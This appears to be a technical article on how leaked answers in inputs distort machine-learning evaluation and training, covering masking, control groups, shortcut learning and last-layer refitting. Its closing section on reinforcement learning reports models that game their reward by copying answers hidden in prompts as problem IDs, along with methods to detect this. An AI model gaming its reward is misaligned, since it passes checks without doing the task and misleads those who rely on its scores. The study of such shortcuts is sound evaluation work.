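| How the input reveals the answer | Most suitable method | What can remain |
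|---|---|---|
| It states the answer | Delete the name, its synonyms and its codes, then search again | Typical symptoms, drugs and descriptions |
| It records what happened afterwards | Keep only entries stored before decision time | Later edits and wrongly dated entries |
| It records someone's earlier judgement | Withhold the field, if the use calls for it | The same judgement in notes and orders |
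| The label was calculated from it | Withhold all the inputs to the calculation, or change the label | Fields that closely track those inputs |
| Its author wrote it with hindsight | Replace it with a text from before the answer was known | Little hindsight, but the early text may lack evidence |

Masking every number works only when the answers are numbers, such as section numbers in a legal code. Even then, the titles that go with them also need to be masked.

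For later events, a time cutoff is better than a list of phrases because nobody has to predict how an officer or a doctor will word things. But a crash narrative has one date for the whole text, so a cutoff would remove all of it or none of it. A phrase list is more practical there, and a search like the one by Chhetri and colleagues produces a much better list than guesswork would. A lower threshold would catch more clues but would also remove more legitimate evidence.

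If an early judgement shows only in a test order, neither a cutoff nor a phrase list will remove it. Withholding the orders is more reliable, but makes sense only if the people using the output already know what the orders reveal.

Hindsight text is the only kind that no amount of deletion can reliably fix, so the team should use an early text where one exists. If the early record is too thin to be the only input, as in MIMIC-IV, Zhu and colleagues recommend still testing the model on it and reporting that score beside the main one.

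## What masking shows about a finished model

Suppose a model grades 90% of a set of crash reports correctly, but only 70% after a team masks the phrases about ambulances and hospitals. The model may never have learned to judge a crash from speed, impact and seat belts, and used the leaked phrases instead, in which case the team should stop relying on it. Or it may be able to judge a crash well enough but have used the leaked phrases because they were easier, and something about the masked text then interfered with its judgment. The team may then only need a better mask.

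Masking changes a finished model's input but not its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the model can still do whatever it could already do from the evidence. Masking can change only how the model reaches its output and what the test measures.

If accuracy doesn't fall, the model evidently doesn't need the masked phrases, but it may still have relied on them when they were present. For example, the math tutor from the answer-key study solved 78% of its problems without the key but often copied a wrong key when given one.

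A fall in the model's score after masking is harder to interpret, because real masks change much more than the leak. If a mask removed only the leak, a model able to work out the answer from the evidence would do so, and any fall would mean that the model lacked that ability. (The model might also have learned to guess whenever the usual clue is absent, but for anyone using it, that is equivalent to lacking the ability.)

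### What else a mask changes

A mask can make the input look unlike anything the model saw in training. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a model that correctly finds a tumor in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when they black out parts of the image away from the tumor. Such errors lean systematically toward one answer. Sridhar and colleagues reduced this bias with a small correction to the model's output scores, without changing the model. At least part of the drop in accuracy under masking therefore comes from the mask, not from a missing ability.

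In text, the wording of the placeholder can matter a lot. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a strong model rewrites source passages and a smaller model answers a question from the rewrite. They tested whether rewriting helps because it organizes the evidence or because it states the answer. On 829 questions, they replaced the answer in the rewrite with one of five placeholders and measured how much the smaller model's answers overlapped with the correct ones.

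The smaller model scored 17.5 out of 100 with the original passages and 62.2 with the unmasked rewrite. When the word "mask" in square brackets replaced the answer in the rewrite, the model scored 21.6, which would suggest that the rewrite helps a little even without the answer. With the word "thing" it scored 9.7, and the other three placeholders also left it below 17.5. A team that tried only one placeholder could have concluded either that the masked rewrite helps or that it hurts. On a second dataset, all five placeholders supported the same conclusion.

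Residual leakage has the opposite effect and makes the fall too small. Researchers who test models on old financial news often replace company names so that the model can't recall what happened to the stock. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports a test in which models had to identify the company in 400 masked cases, choosing each time from four of similar size in the same sector. Commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 28%. Recognizing a company makes it possible for a model to remember the stock price, though it doesn't show that the model does. The placeholders can also add a clue, as Zhu and colleagues found with hospital summaries.

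Masking does the least damage when the identifying details and the evidence are in separate fields. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a stock-trading test that replaces the company's ticker symbol and the date but calculates returns and volatility from the real prices. Attempts to recover both the company and the date succeeded at most 1.5% of the time, though the company alone may be easier to guess. In a crash narrative, the leak and the evidence can be in the same sentence, so separating them is rarely possible.

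### How much legitimate clues are worth

Two medical studies measured information loss by removing clues that a doctor would be entitled to use. For *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), two physicians and two senior interns prepared 40 rare cases in five versions: the full text, one without the name of the diagnosis, one without the strongest clue, one without the two strongest clues, and one with most of the telling details removed or generalized. GPT-4o-mini and a specialist medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1, diagnosed each version. The three middle rows of the table are back-calculated from each model's total number of failures and, for each version, the share of those failures in which the correct diagnosis appeared in the model's reasoning, both of which come from the study.

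| Version of the case | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Name of the diagnosis removed | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Strongest clue also removed | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Two strongest clues removed | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Most telling details removed | 32.5% | 22.5% |

GPT-4o-mini's score fell 62.5 points from the top row to the bottom. Removing the name accounted for 30 of those points, and removing legitimate evidence accounted for the other 32.5. For HuatuoGPT-o1, the corresponding drops were 17.5 and 37.5 points. These figures are rough because there were only 40 cases, each worth 2.5 points, but losing legitimate evidence lowered both models' scores at least as much as losing the name did.

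Some results seem to suggest that the models had more ability than they displayed. HuatuoGPT-o1 diagnosed 92.5% of the cases correctly from at least one version of the text, but only 77.5% from the full text. It got some cases wrong with more information and right with less. In 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the correct diagnosis appeared in its written reasoning but not as its final answer. Ajmal M. and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have knowledge they fail to use.

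That interpretation is too generous. The models had five attempts at each case, so the 92.5% overstates what they can do reliably. The prompt also told them to list three to five possible diagnoses, and mentioning the right one before giving a wrong answer is much easier than choosing it.

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) used masking where no leak was involved. It took 469 diagnostic cases and hid one kind of information at a time from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The model's accuracy fell by 19.8 points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination.

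The same model could then ask follow-up questions of a simulated patient with access to the full record. On one of the three sets of cases, this raised accuracy by 23.7 points when imaging was hidden and by 11.5 points when laboratory results were hidden. The weights were identical throughout, so the model's skill at diagnosis did not change when results were hidden or recovered. If a team masks a field that contains both a leaked diagnosis and the laboratory results, a 20-point fall in accuracy could come entirely from losing the results.

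### Subtracting a control group

A team can estimate the information loss and subtract it. It needs a group of comparable records in which the mask hides words that reveal nothing about the answer. In crash reports, "were transported" might sometimes refer to damaged cars on their way to a storage lot. If the same mask is applied to both groups, then

fall on leaking records = effect of the leak + information loss + effect of the placeholder

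fall on control records = information loss + effect of the placeholder

and subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of the leak. If accuracy falls by 20 points on the leaking records and by 6 on the control records, about 14 points are due to the leak.

The correction also changes the estimate of the model's ability. If the model got 90% of the leaking records right before masking and 70% after, and the mask itself accounts for about 6 points of that drop, its ability on those records is closer to 70 + 6 = 76% than to 70%.

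This assumes that information loss and the placeholder would have lowered accuracy equally in both groups, which could easily be wrong. A sentence about the hospital may also mention that a passenger was unconscious at the scene, which is legitimate evidence, while a sentence about a tow truck has no such evidence. Masking then removes more legitimate evidence from the leaking records than from the controls, and the 14-point estimate is too high. The control records may also be harder or easier to begin with, so the team should match the two groups on accuracy, length and the mix of correct answers.

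Leakage that remains after masking biases the estimate downward, and a control group can't correct for it. If the masked narratives still mention an ambulance, both the 20-point fall and the 14-point figure are too small.

Small samples are a problem too. If w is the share of records that go from right to wrong after masking, r is the share that go from wrong to right, and n is the number of records, then

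variance of the fall = (w + r − (w − r)²) / n.

Suppose each group has 200 records, with w = 0.24 and r = 0.04 for the leaking records, and w = 0.09 and r = 0.03 for the controls. The variances are 0.0012 and about 0.0006, so the standard error of the difference is √0.0018, or about 4.2 points. The 95% interval for the effect of the leak is about 6 to 22 points.

When no comparable records exist, a team can mask unrelated words in the same records instead. Li and colleagues did this by hiding a random span as long as the answer. In one of their twelve comparisons, hiding the answer lowered the smaller model's score by 40.7 points and hiding the random span lowered it by 12.5, a difference of 28.2 points. Across all twelve, the difference ranged from 28 to 64 points.

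This removes the effect of the placeholder, but a random span usually contains less evidence than the answer does. In these tasks the answer is also supposed to be in the source passages, since the model has to find it there. The 28 to 64 points therefore measure how much the smaller model depends on seeing the answer, not how much it cheats.

### Fact-checking without names

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* tests whether a language model judges a claim by its content or remembers how events turned out. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC without any evidence and asked whether each was true. They then used software to replace names, places, dates and similar details with placeholders, and asked again.

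| Measure | Original claims | Masked claims | Always answering "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Recall of true claims | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Recall of false claims | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1 |

After masking, accuracy fell by only 3 points, but the model recognized far fewer of the true claims. It got about 240 more true claims wrong and about 160 more false claims right, a net loss of about 80 claims. The masked model did no better than calling every claim false, which a team looking only at accuracy would have missed.

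Part of this could be information loss, since a claim without names is harder for anyone to check. The researchers therefore ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims, and so couldn't have included the outcomes of those claims. Its recall of true claims rose from 0.394 to 0.686 after masking. Qwen's result differs from this change by 0.582 (95% interval 0.533 to 0.630). The training text of a third model, phi-4, probably did include the outcomes, and its recall fell from 0.277 to 0.039.

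GPT-2-XL is a poor control for the researchers' conclusion that most of Qwen's drop came from losing access to remembered outcomes. Its accuracy on the original claims was 0.606, below the 0.679 from always answering "false". A model that makes so little use of names loses little when they are removed, so its results can't show how much the missing information would hurt a stronger model. Placeholders also pushed the two models in opposite directions, which contradicts the assumption that masking would affect both alike.

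To test whether the placeholders had simply pushed Qwen toward "false", the researchers compared how much its confidence fell on true and false claims. It fell by 0.279 on true claims and 0.089 on false ones, a gap they attribute to memory. However, Qwen already labeled most of the false claims false, so its confidence in them had less room to fall. The relative drops were closer, with "true" verdicts falling by 69% for true claims and 59% for false ones.

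The names helped Qwen tell true claims from false ones. Before masking, the odds of a "true" verdict were about 4.0 times as high for a true claim as for a false one, and after masking they were about 2.2 times as high. That change is much smaller than one would expect from the drop in recall, and some of it may have occurred because masking kept Qwen from using ordinary background knowledge about the people and places in the claims.

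The mask also garbled some claims. One said that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19. The software labeled "COVID-19" as a person's name, so the masked claim described a country with a vaccine to fight a person. Qwen's confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.00, but the masked claim makes so little sense that a drop would be reasonable whether or not the model remembered the news.

### Evidence from after the claim

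Hiding names is meant to stop a model from using outcomes it remembers from training, but it often fails. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites earlier work in which models repeated past economic figures almost exactly, despite masking and instructions to ignore anything after a certain date.

The fact-checking study measured leaks in the input separately, by giving Qwen up to five pieces of evidence for each of 2,513 claims. Qwen's accuracy was 75.3% with no evidence, 78.2% with only evidence dated before the claim, and 84.4% with evidence from any date. Removing the date limit therefore raised accuracy by 6.3 points before rounding (95% interval 4.9 to 7.8).

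The stricter test gave the model no evidence for the 54% of claims that lacked dated early evidence. Adding late or undated evidence raised accuracy on these claims by 9.0 points. It raised accuracy by 3.1 points on the other 46%, where the model had evidence in both tests. The researchers treat 3.1 points as the most hindsight could have contributed, because their filter also removed older pages with no reliable date.

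That limit applies only to the 46% of claims with early evidence. They account for about 1.4 of the overall 6.3 points (0.46 × 3.1), and the rest comes from claims with no early evidence. Some of the remainder could also be hindsight, since a late page may report how the story ended. The data can't separate that effect from the benefit of having any evidence at all.

On QuanTemp++, a second collection of claims, the gain was only 0.05 points. For 70% of those claims, the model received the same evidence in both tests, so there was hardly any hindsight to remove.

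Masking a leak may leave a model's score unchanged if the model has another way to reach the leaked answer. In the study, the researchers trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal representations, and its accuracy hardly changed when they replaced early evidence with late evidence. They suspect that the classifier relied on what Qwen remembered and made little use of the evidence. When they limited how much it could draw from those representations, the late evidence helped it recognize true claims, by as much as 9.7 points. The results varied a lot between runs, so only the direction is informative.

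### Events the model cannot remember

Testing the same model on events after its training ended is a better control than testing an older model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, used 2,488 earnings calls from after October 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data ends. The model estimated the likelihood that each company's credit rating would be cut within a year, once from the original transcript and once from each of two masked versions. It couldn't have seen the outcomes in training, so any advantage of the original text must come from information that the masks removed.

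Wu and colleagues found that the model's estimates predicted downgrades better when they were based on the original text than on the masked versions. When the estimate was one standard deviation higher, the probability of a downgrade was 6.1 percentage points higher with the original text, but only 4.7 and 4.9 points higher with the masked versions. The masked estimates added nothing useful to the estimate from the original text.

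The simpler masking method left 67% of the company names identifiable and the more thorough one left only 9%, but both lost about the same amount of information, so hiding less doesn't necessarily keep more of the evidence.

Wu and colleagues also had the model quote the passages behind its judgement. They attribute about 41% of the loss to the model choosing different passages or losing a reason, and about 59% to it reading the same passage differently. For example, a plan to lay off 10,000 workers could be a bad sign at a struggling retailer but a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. With the name and the number masked, the two announcements look the same. When they added calls from the year before the cutoff, the model's estimates were no more accurate for those than for the later calls, so they found no sign of hindsight for the masks to remove. A researcher who had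 only the earlier calls could have mistaken the whole loss for a successful removal of hindsight.

### Getting the answer from part of the input

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that a model's success with only part of the input, such as the leaking field, doesn't show that it can't do the real task. A person who has to answer from the leak alone will use it, but may still learn the task properly when given the whole input.

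Srikanth and Rudinger tested this on SNLI, the language-inference dataset in which workers had written each hypothesis to fit a label. The model RoBERTa was right 70% of the time from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise as well. They then rewrote the premises of 300 examples so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis that a girl was riding her ox in a desert, the original premise put her in a green field and the new one put her in the Sahara. A model that read only the hypothesis would give the old answer and be wrong.

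RoBERTa got about 73% of the edited examples right, and about 75% of another 300 from a related task. A simple model that only counts words and short phrases got 16% and 24%. So RoBERTa had learned to use the premise. But it still did much worse than its usual 91%, and it was right only 42% of the time when the label changed from "neither" to "implies". These results don't support the title's claim that models don't ignore the context.

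In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues extended the test to ten datasets. They replaced the premise with one from another example chosen at random and checked whether the model changed its answer to "neither". They replaced the premise rather than deleting it because a model's response to half an input may reflect only how unfamiliar the input looks.

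Models changed their answers 97–100% of the time on RTE, another inference dataset, but only 47–82% of the time on MNLI. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, they changed about 98% of their answers, even though other models had scored very well there when given only part of the input. A good score from part of the input was therefore a poor guide to how a model given the full input behaved. The swap is also an easy test, since a model that only looks for shared words would pass it.

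One result shows especially clearly that a model can become more accurate while relying more on a shortcut. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its MNLI answers after the swap. With three examples of each label, it changed only 62.0%, even though its accuracy on the normal test rose. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the prompt alone moved it toward the shortcut.

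Newer models may need some ability to succeed when given only part of the input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer choices to multiple-choice questions but not the questions. All of them beat random guessing, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on grade-school science questions. In one case, a model used a crude trick, picking a car engine because the other choices belonged in a kitchen. The trick stopped working when the researchers replaced the engine with a kitchen item.

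More often, the models' written reasoning recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question on the science test, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it also chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, and written reasoning doesn't reliably show what determined an answer. Still, working out a question from its answer choices is closer to using scientific knowledge than to using a trick.

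This defense is much weaker for a field that states the answer. A model that reads "were transported to a university hospital" and answers "injury" needs to understand English but not crashes, so its success doesn't show whether it can grade a crash. To find out, a team could mask the hospital sentence, change the collision from a scrape in a parking lot to a rollover at highway speed, and see whether the grade changes.

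## What changes when a model is trained without the leaked answer

Masking a leak before training can change a model's ability because it changes what the model learns. Suppose a neural network trains on crash reports that include the sentence about the hospital. It can grade most of them correctly by looking for that sentence, and may then learn very little about speed or seat belts from the rest of its training. If the team masks the sentence first, the network can improve only by learning from the details of the crash.

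Researchers disagree about how much a leaked answer keeps a model from learning the evidence it was meant to use. In some experiments networks ignored that evidence entirely, and in others they learned it almost as well as they would have without the leak.

### Why a leak slows learning from the evidence

Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with images that combined a handwritten digit with a photo, both of which predicted the label. The networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, and changing the photo did not affect their answers. A network trained only on the photos still got 95.4% right. In an artificial dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, scrambling all the complex features left the AUROC at 1.0, while scrambling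 the simple one lowered it to 0.5.

A logistic model shows how this can happen. Let the label y be +1 for an injury and −1 for no injury, let e be a number that summarizes the evidence, and let f be the leaking field. The model gives each a weight and adds them up, so its score is s = w₁e + w₂f. The probability it assigns to the correct label is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−ys)), and the loss that training tries to reduce is −ln p. Each record then pushes the evidence weight w₁ by an amount proportional to

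−∂(loss)/∂w₁ = (1 − p) × y × e.

The factor 1 − p is the error the model still makes on that record. At the start p is 0.5, so the factor is also 0.5. If the leaking field is easier to learn than the evidence, its weight grows first and p may soon reach 0.99. The factor is then 0.01, and the record changes the evidence weight a fiftieth as much as it did at the start, although the evidence is just as informative.

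If some records lack the leak, they can keep the model learning from the evidence. Suppose 5% of the records lack it, and the model is still at p = 0.5 on those. If the evidence is equally strong everywhere, they contribute 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the average push, and the other 95% contribute 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The 5% without the leak then supply nearly three quarters of what the model learns from the evidence.

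*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved a stronger result for a simplified network with two linked features and a penalty on large weights. Making the stronger feature even stronger reduces the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training, so the weaker feature isn't just learned later. In a small experiment, shifting two groups of points slightly apart made a network ignore one of the two coordinates, and longer training didn't help. To fix this, the paper proposes penalizing large output scores instead of large weights, which discourages the model from becoming so confident that it stops learning.

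Whether more data helps depends on how reliable the leak is. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) generated unlimited artificial data and controlled how often a simple shortcut agreed with the true rule. Networks learned the true rule more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable. But even when the shortcut and the rule agreed 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the rule perfectly. With a limited dataset, the delay led to worse performance.

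Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this as a tradeoff between the length of a rule and the number of bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose a rule based on the leak takes 100 bits to describe, and correcting its errors takes an average of 0.1 bits per record. A rule that also uses the evidence takes 5,100 bits and makes no errors. The longer rule gives a smaller total only with more than 5,000 / 0.1 = 50,000 records. If the leak is always right, the short rule makes no errors either, so its total stays smaller however much data there is. The theory also predicts that more data can lead a model to pick up complex cues that are unreliable. Hindsight text could be one such cue, since the clue is in the choice of details.

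### What a network learns despite the shortcut

The earlier layers of a network turn each input into a list of features, and the last layer weighs these features to produce an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that networks often learn the useful features but give the shortcut too much weight in the last layer.

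The experiments used photos of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, the background usually or always matched the bird. The table gives accuracy on the worst-scoring group, which for real backgrounds is typically birds in the wrong setting.

| Training images | Tested on real backgrounds | Tested on plain gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
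| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain gray background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Once the background is removed, the network in the second row does almost as well as the network that never had a background to rely on. The second-row network only seems to have learned hardly anything about birds when the background is present.

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, so they may have learned the relevant features before training on images with the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images that combined two pictures, with a digit as the shortcut and the other picture as the harder feature. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, the researchers could recover the harder feature from the network's internal features almost perfectly. When the digit always matched, they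 could still recover the harder feature if the second picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but they were far less successful with photos of cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than digits.

One way to repair the model is to replace its last layer with one trained on a small set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. In the standard bird test, this raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 74.9% to 92.9%.

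Refitting also worked for BERT, an early language model. On MultiNLI, the language-inference dataset, where words such as "no" and "never" often appear in contradictions, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 65.9% to 74.7%. In a test of recognizing toxic comments, where the shortcut was a mention of a group such as women or Muslims, it raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%. Average accuracy on that test fell from 92.1% to 87.2% because the shortcut had been helping on ordinary examples.

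### How far refitting the last layer can go

Later work found that refitting the last layer often removes only part of the error a shortcut adds. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) took image networks pretrained on ImageNet, then trained some parts on clean data and the rest on data in which 127 of every 128 images contained a shortcut. Training only the last layer on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error, depending on the network and the dataset. The remainder came from the earlier layers.

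A shortcut that is always reliable in training can do more damage. Du (2023, *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*) paired photos from four classes with digits so that each digit narrowed the answer to two classes. The digit 1, for instance, appeared only with automobiles and cats, so the network needed the photo only to tell a vehicle from an animal. When Du then let any digit appear with any photo, the network distinguished vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time but chose the correct label out of the four only 49.24% of the time. Refitting the last layer raised four-label accuracy to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the photos alone.

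Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss. The network had learned to use the evidence for what the digit did not reveal, but had largely failed to learn the evidence that the digit made unnecessary. A crash narrative that mentions an ambulance could have the same effect. If the ambulance rules out the no-injury grade, a model may learn to separate moderate from severe crashes but still be poor at recognizing crashes without injuries.

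Refitting doesn't remove the shortcut from the network either. Qiu and colleagues found that one group of neurons learned the shortcut and another learned the true rule. Refitting works mainly by giving less weight to the shortcut neurons, they found. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples but left the model susceptible to the shortcut.

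How much a model learns from the evidence when a field leaks the answer depends on the same conditions. The revealing phrases in crash reports are missing from many records and don't always match the grade, so a model can still improve by using the evidence. The total score in the toddler autism data is the worst case because it is simple and always right, which leaves a model little to gain from the evidence.

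Newer language models know a great deal before they are trained on a particular task, but they can still learn to depend on a shortcut. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) gives the example of beer reviews in which professionals write formally and give low ratings, so a model can learn to predict the rating from the style. The paper tested models from BERT to Llama, and none was robust to every type of shortcut.

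Models can do far worse without the leaked answer, as Jia and Wu's math models did if the label had always been right in training. Those models may have kept much of the skill they had before this training, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

### Training and testing with and without the leak

A team can separate these possibilities by training one model with the leaked answer and another without it, then testing both models with and without it. The accuracies below are invented.

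| | Tested with the leak | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the leak | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Trained without the leak | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The first model's score falls from 0.97 to 0.58, a drop of 0.39, when the leak disappears. A team sees this drop when it masks the input of a finished model. Lost evidence and an unfamiliar placeholder can also contribute to it.

The most informative comparison is between the two models on masked records, where the first scores 0.58 and the second 0.74. Both models have the same information, so the 0.16 gap must come from training, not lost evidence. Most of it probably reflects what the first model failed to learn from the evidence, although the second model also benefits from having been trained on masked text.

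The remaining difference, 0.97 − 0.74 = 0.23, is how far the original score exceeds that of the same kind of model trained and tested on masked records. If the mask also hides legitimate evidence, some of the 0.23 comes from losing that evidence. The two smaller differences add up to the 0.39, so a team that only tests a finished model on masked records measures the total and can't separate them.

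The fourth score, for a model that trains without the leak and then receives it, is a useful check. A model trained from scratch has never learned what the leaking phrases mean, so they should make little difference. A pretrained language model may already know that "transported to a hospital" suggests an injury, and could score well above 0.74. The score can also fall if the extra material distracts the model. In the bird experiment, the network trained on plain gray backgrounds dropped from 95.5% to 75.2% when tested on real backgrounds, because it had never learned to ignore them.

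Suppose the team refits the last layer of the first model on masked records, and its accuracy without the leak rises from 0.58 to 0.73. That recovers 0.15 of the 0.16 gap, so the earlier layers were already producing nearly all the features needed to judge a crash. Training with the leak had mostly caused the last layer to give those features too little weight, and refitting that layer is enough to fix the problem. If refitting raised accuracy only to 0.60, the useful features would be missing or hard to extract, and the team would need to retrain the whole network on masked records.

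For a pretrained model, the team should add another control by fitting a new last layer to the network as it was before any training on crash reports. If that model also reaches 0.73, the useful features came from pretraining, and training with the leak added nothing to them.

A small difference in accuracy may be due to chance. With 1,000 test records, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points, so 0.73 and 0.74 are too close to tell apart. Two training runs on the same data can also give different results, so the team should repeat each run with several random starting points.

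Published studies often lack one of the scores. For example, Chhetri and colleagues compared models trained and tested on full crash narratives with models trained and tested on masked ones, which correspond to the 0.97 and the 0.74. Without a score for the first models on masked narratives, the equivalent of the 0.58, their results can't show whether the revealing phrases kept those models from learning about crashes.

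### Medical sounds and steam traps

In *Language Models as Semantic Teachers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to interpret recordings of coughs, breathing and heartbeats. GPT-4o first wrote a short clinical report for each recording from the available patient data, which could include the diagnosis. They then trained the audio model to make its internal representation of each recording more like a language model's representation of the report.

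To check whether the diagnoses explained the results, the researchers generated new reports that left out the revealing words and retrained the model. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.009, from 0.887 to 0.878, on detecting COVID-19 from coughs. The audio model had scored 0.552 on that test before any training with reports, so the revealing words account for less than 3% of the improvement.

The reports were used only in training, and the models received only sound in testing. The comparison is therefore like the one between 0.58 and 0.74, except that here the model trained with the leak did slightly better. That makes sense because a diagnosis in a report works much like an ordinary training label. The audio model never received the report as an input, so it could not copy the diagnosis and had to learn from the sound. The new reports may also have kept much of the information about the diagnosis.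 One still lists a new continuous cough, a blocked nose and fatigue, which suggest COVID-19 without naming it.

Masking made a much larger difference in an industrial study. In *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring Using Thermoelectric Energy Harvesting*, Malet, Kong and Aragonés (2026) trained models to recognize faults in steam traps, the valves that drain water from steam pipes. Because the researchers had no confirmed faults, they created labels by applying rules to temperature, sound and valve activity. The models received measurements of the same things.

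They first removed fields that directly encoded the labels or the rules. With the 108 inputs left, the best model had a macro-F1 of 0.882. They then removed more fields that might stand in for the rules, including temperature differences and measures of how often the valve opened. This left 81 inputs, and macro-F1 fell to 0.500.

The model was retrained on the smaller set, so an unfamiliar input can't explain the fall. But temperature differences are also good physical evidence of a fault, and Malet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from losing that evidence and how much from losing the leaked answer. Running the missing cells of the four-way experiment wouldn't settle this, because every score measures agreement with the rules. The researchers need faults that someone has confirmed independently. In an earlier study they cite, engineers took some suspect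 traps apart.

Even the 0.500 is hard to interpret, because the data came from only two monitoring devices and, according to the study, two of the six categories, including normal operation, were absent from the test period.

### Reinforcement learning with the answer in the prompt

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, often several times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, copying the answer from the prompt gets the same reward as working it out.

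Wang and colleagues trained models to test TRACE, their method of cutting a model's reasoning short. One learned to copy answers disguised as problem IDs, and it failed once the researchers removed them.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) repeated this setup in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* and followed the model through training. Accuracy on the training problems climbed steeply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. By about step 20, more than 90% of the responses they classified depended on the leaked answer. The flat test accuracy suggests that training added little ability but did not destroy much of what the model already had.

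The researchers also tried to prevent the copying without removing the leak. For each response, they calculated how training on it would change the model's weights, then sorted the responses into two groups by the direction of that change. A strong language model read 16 examples from each group to identify which group contained the copying. On coding problems, this method had an F1 score of about 0.8 for finding copied solutions, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE. Training on responses from the other group brought the model closer to one that had never had access to the leak. The method is therefore useful when a team knows that some prompts leak the answer but can't find them all.

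Other researchers put part of a solution in the prompt on purpose, because models can't learn from problems that are too hard during reinforcement learning. A common method compares several attempts at the same problem and favors the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward and there is no better one to favor. A leaked answer can also make all the rewards equal, since every attempt can succeed by copying it.

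The aim is to give a hint that helps some attempts succeed without doing the whole task. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that adds hints only when all attempts earn the same reward. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model writes the hints and receives a penalty if a hint gives away the final answer or a key calculation.

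Training with hints of this kind can improve a model's performance without them. In *QuestA* (2025), one model trained on hard math problems with partial solutions in the prompt, and another trained on the same problems alone. The first model consistently did better when both were tested without hints. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) reports that a model trained with general guidance improved more slowly at first than one trained by a standard method, but sped up after about 100 steps and finished with higher accuracy.

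The benefit doesn't always last. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt included a hint explaining how to set up each problem. The hint appeared with probability 1 − s/59 at training step s, so it was always there at the start and never at the end. The model used the hint while it was available, and the share of set-up claims the model stated rose from 55% to 92%. On the problems that the hint had made solvable, correct solutions written with it established 62 of 68 disputed claims, but those written late in training without it established 12 of 57.

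On new problems, the model scored 0.009 higher than one trained without the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −0.014 to 0.032). A block of text with no useful content worked equally well. The researchers also trained the model on correct solutions it had written with hints. The share of those problems it could solve rose from 12% to 59%, but it scored 0.05 lower than the comparison model on new problems.
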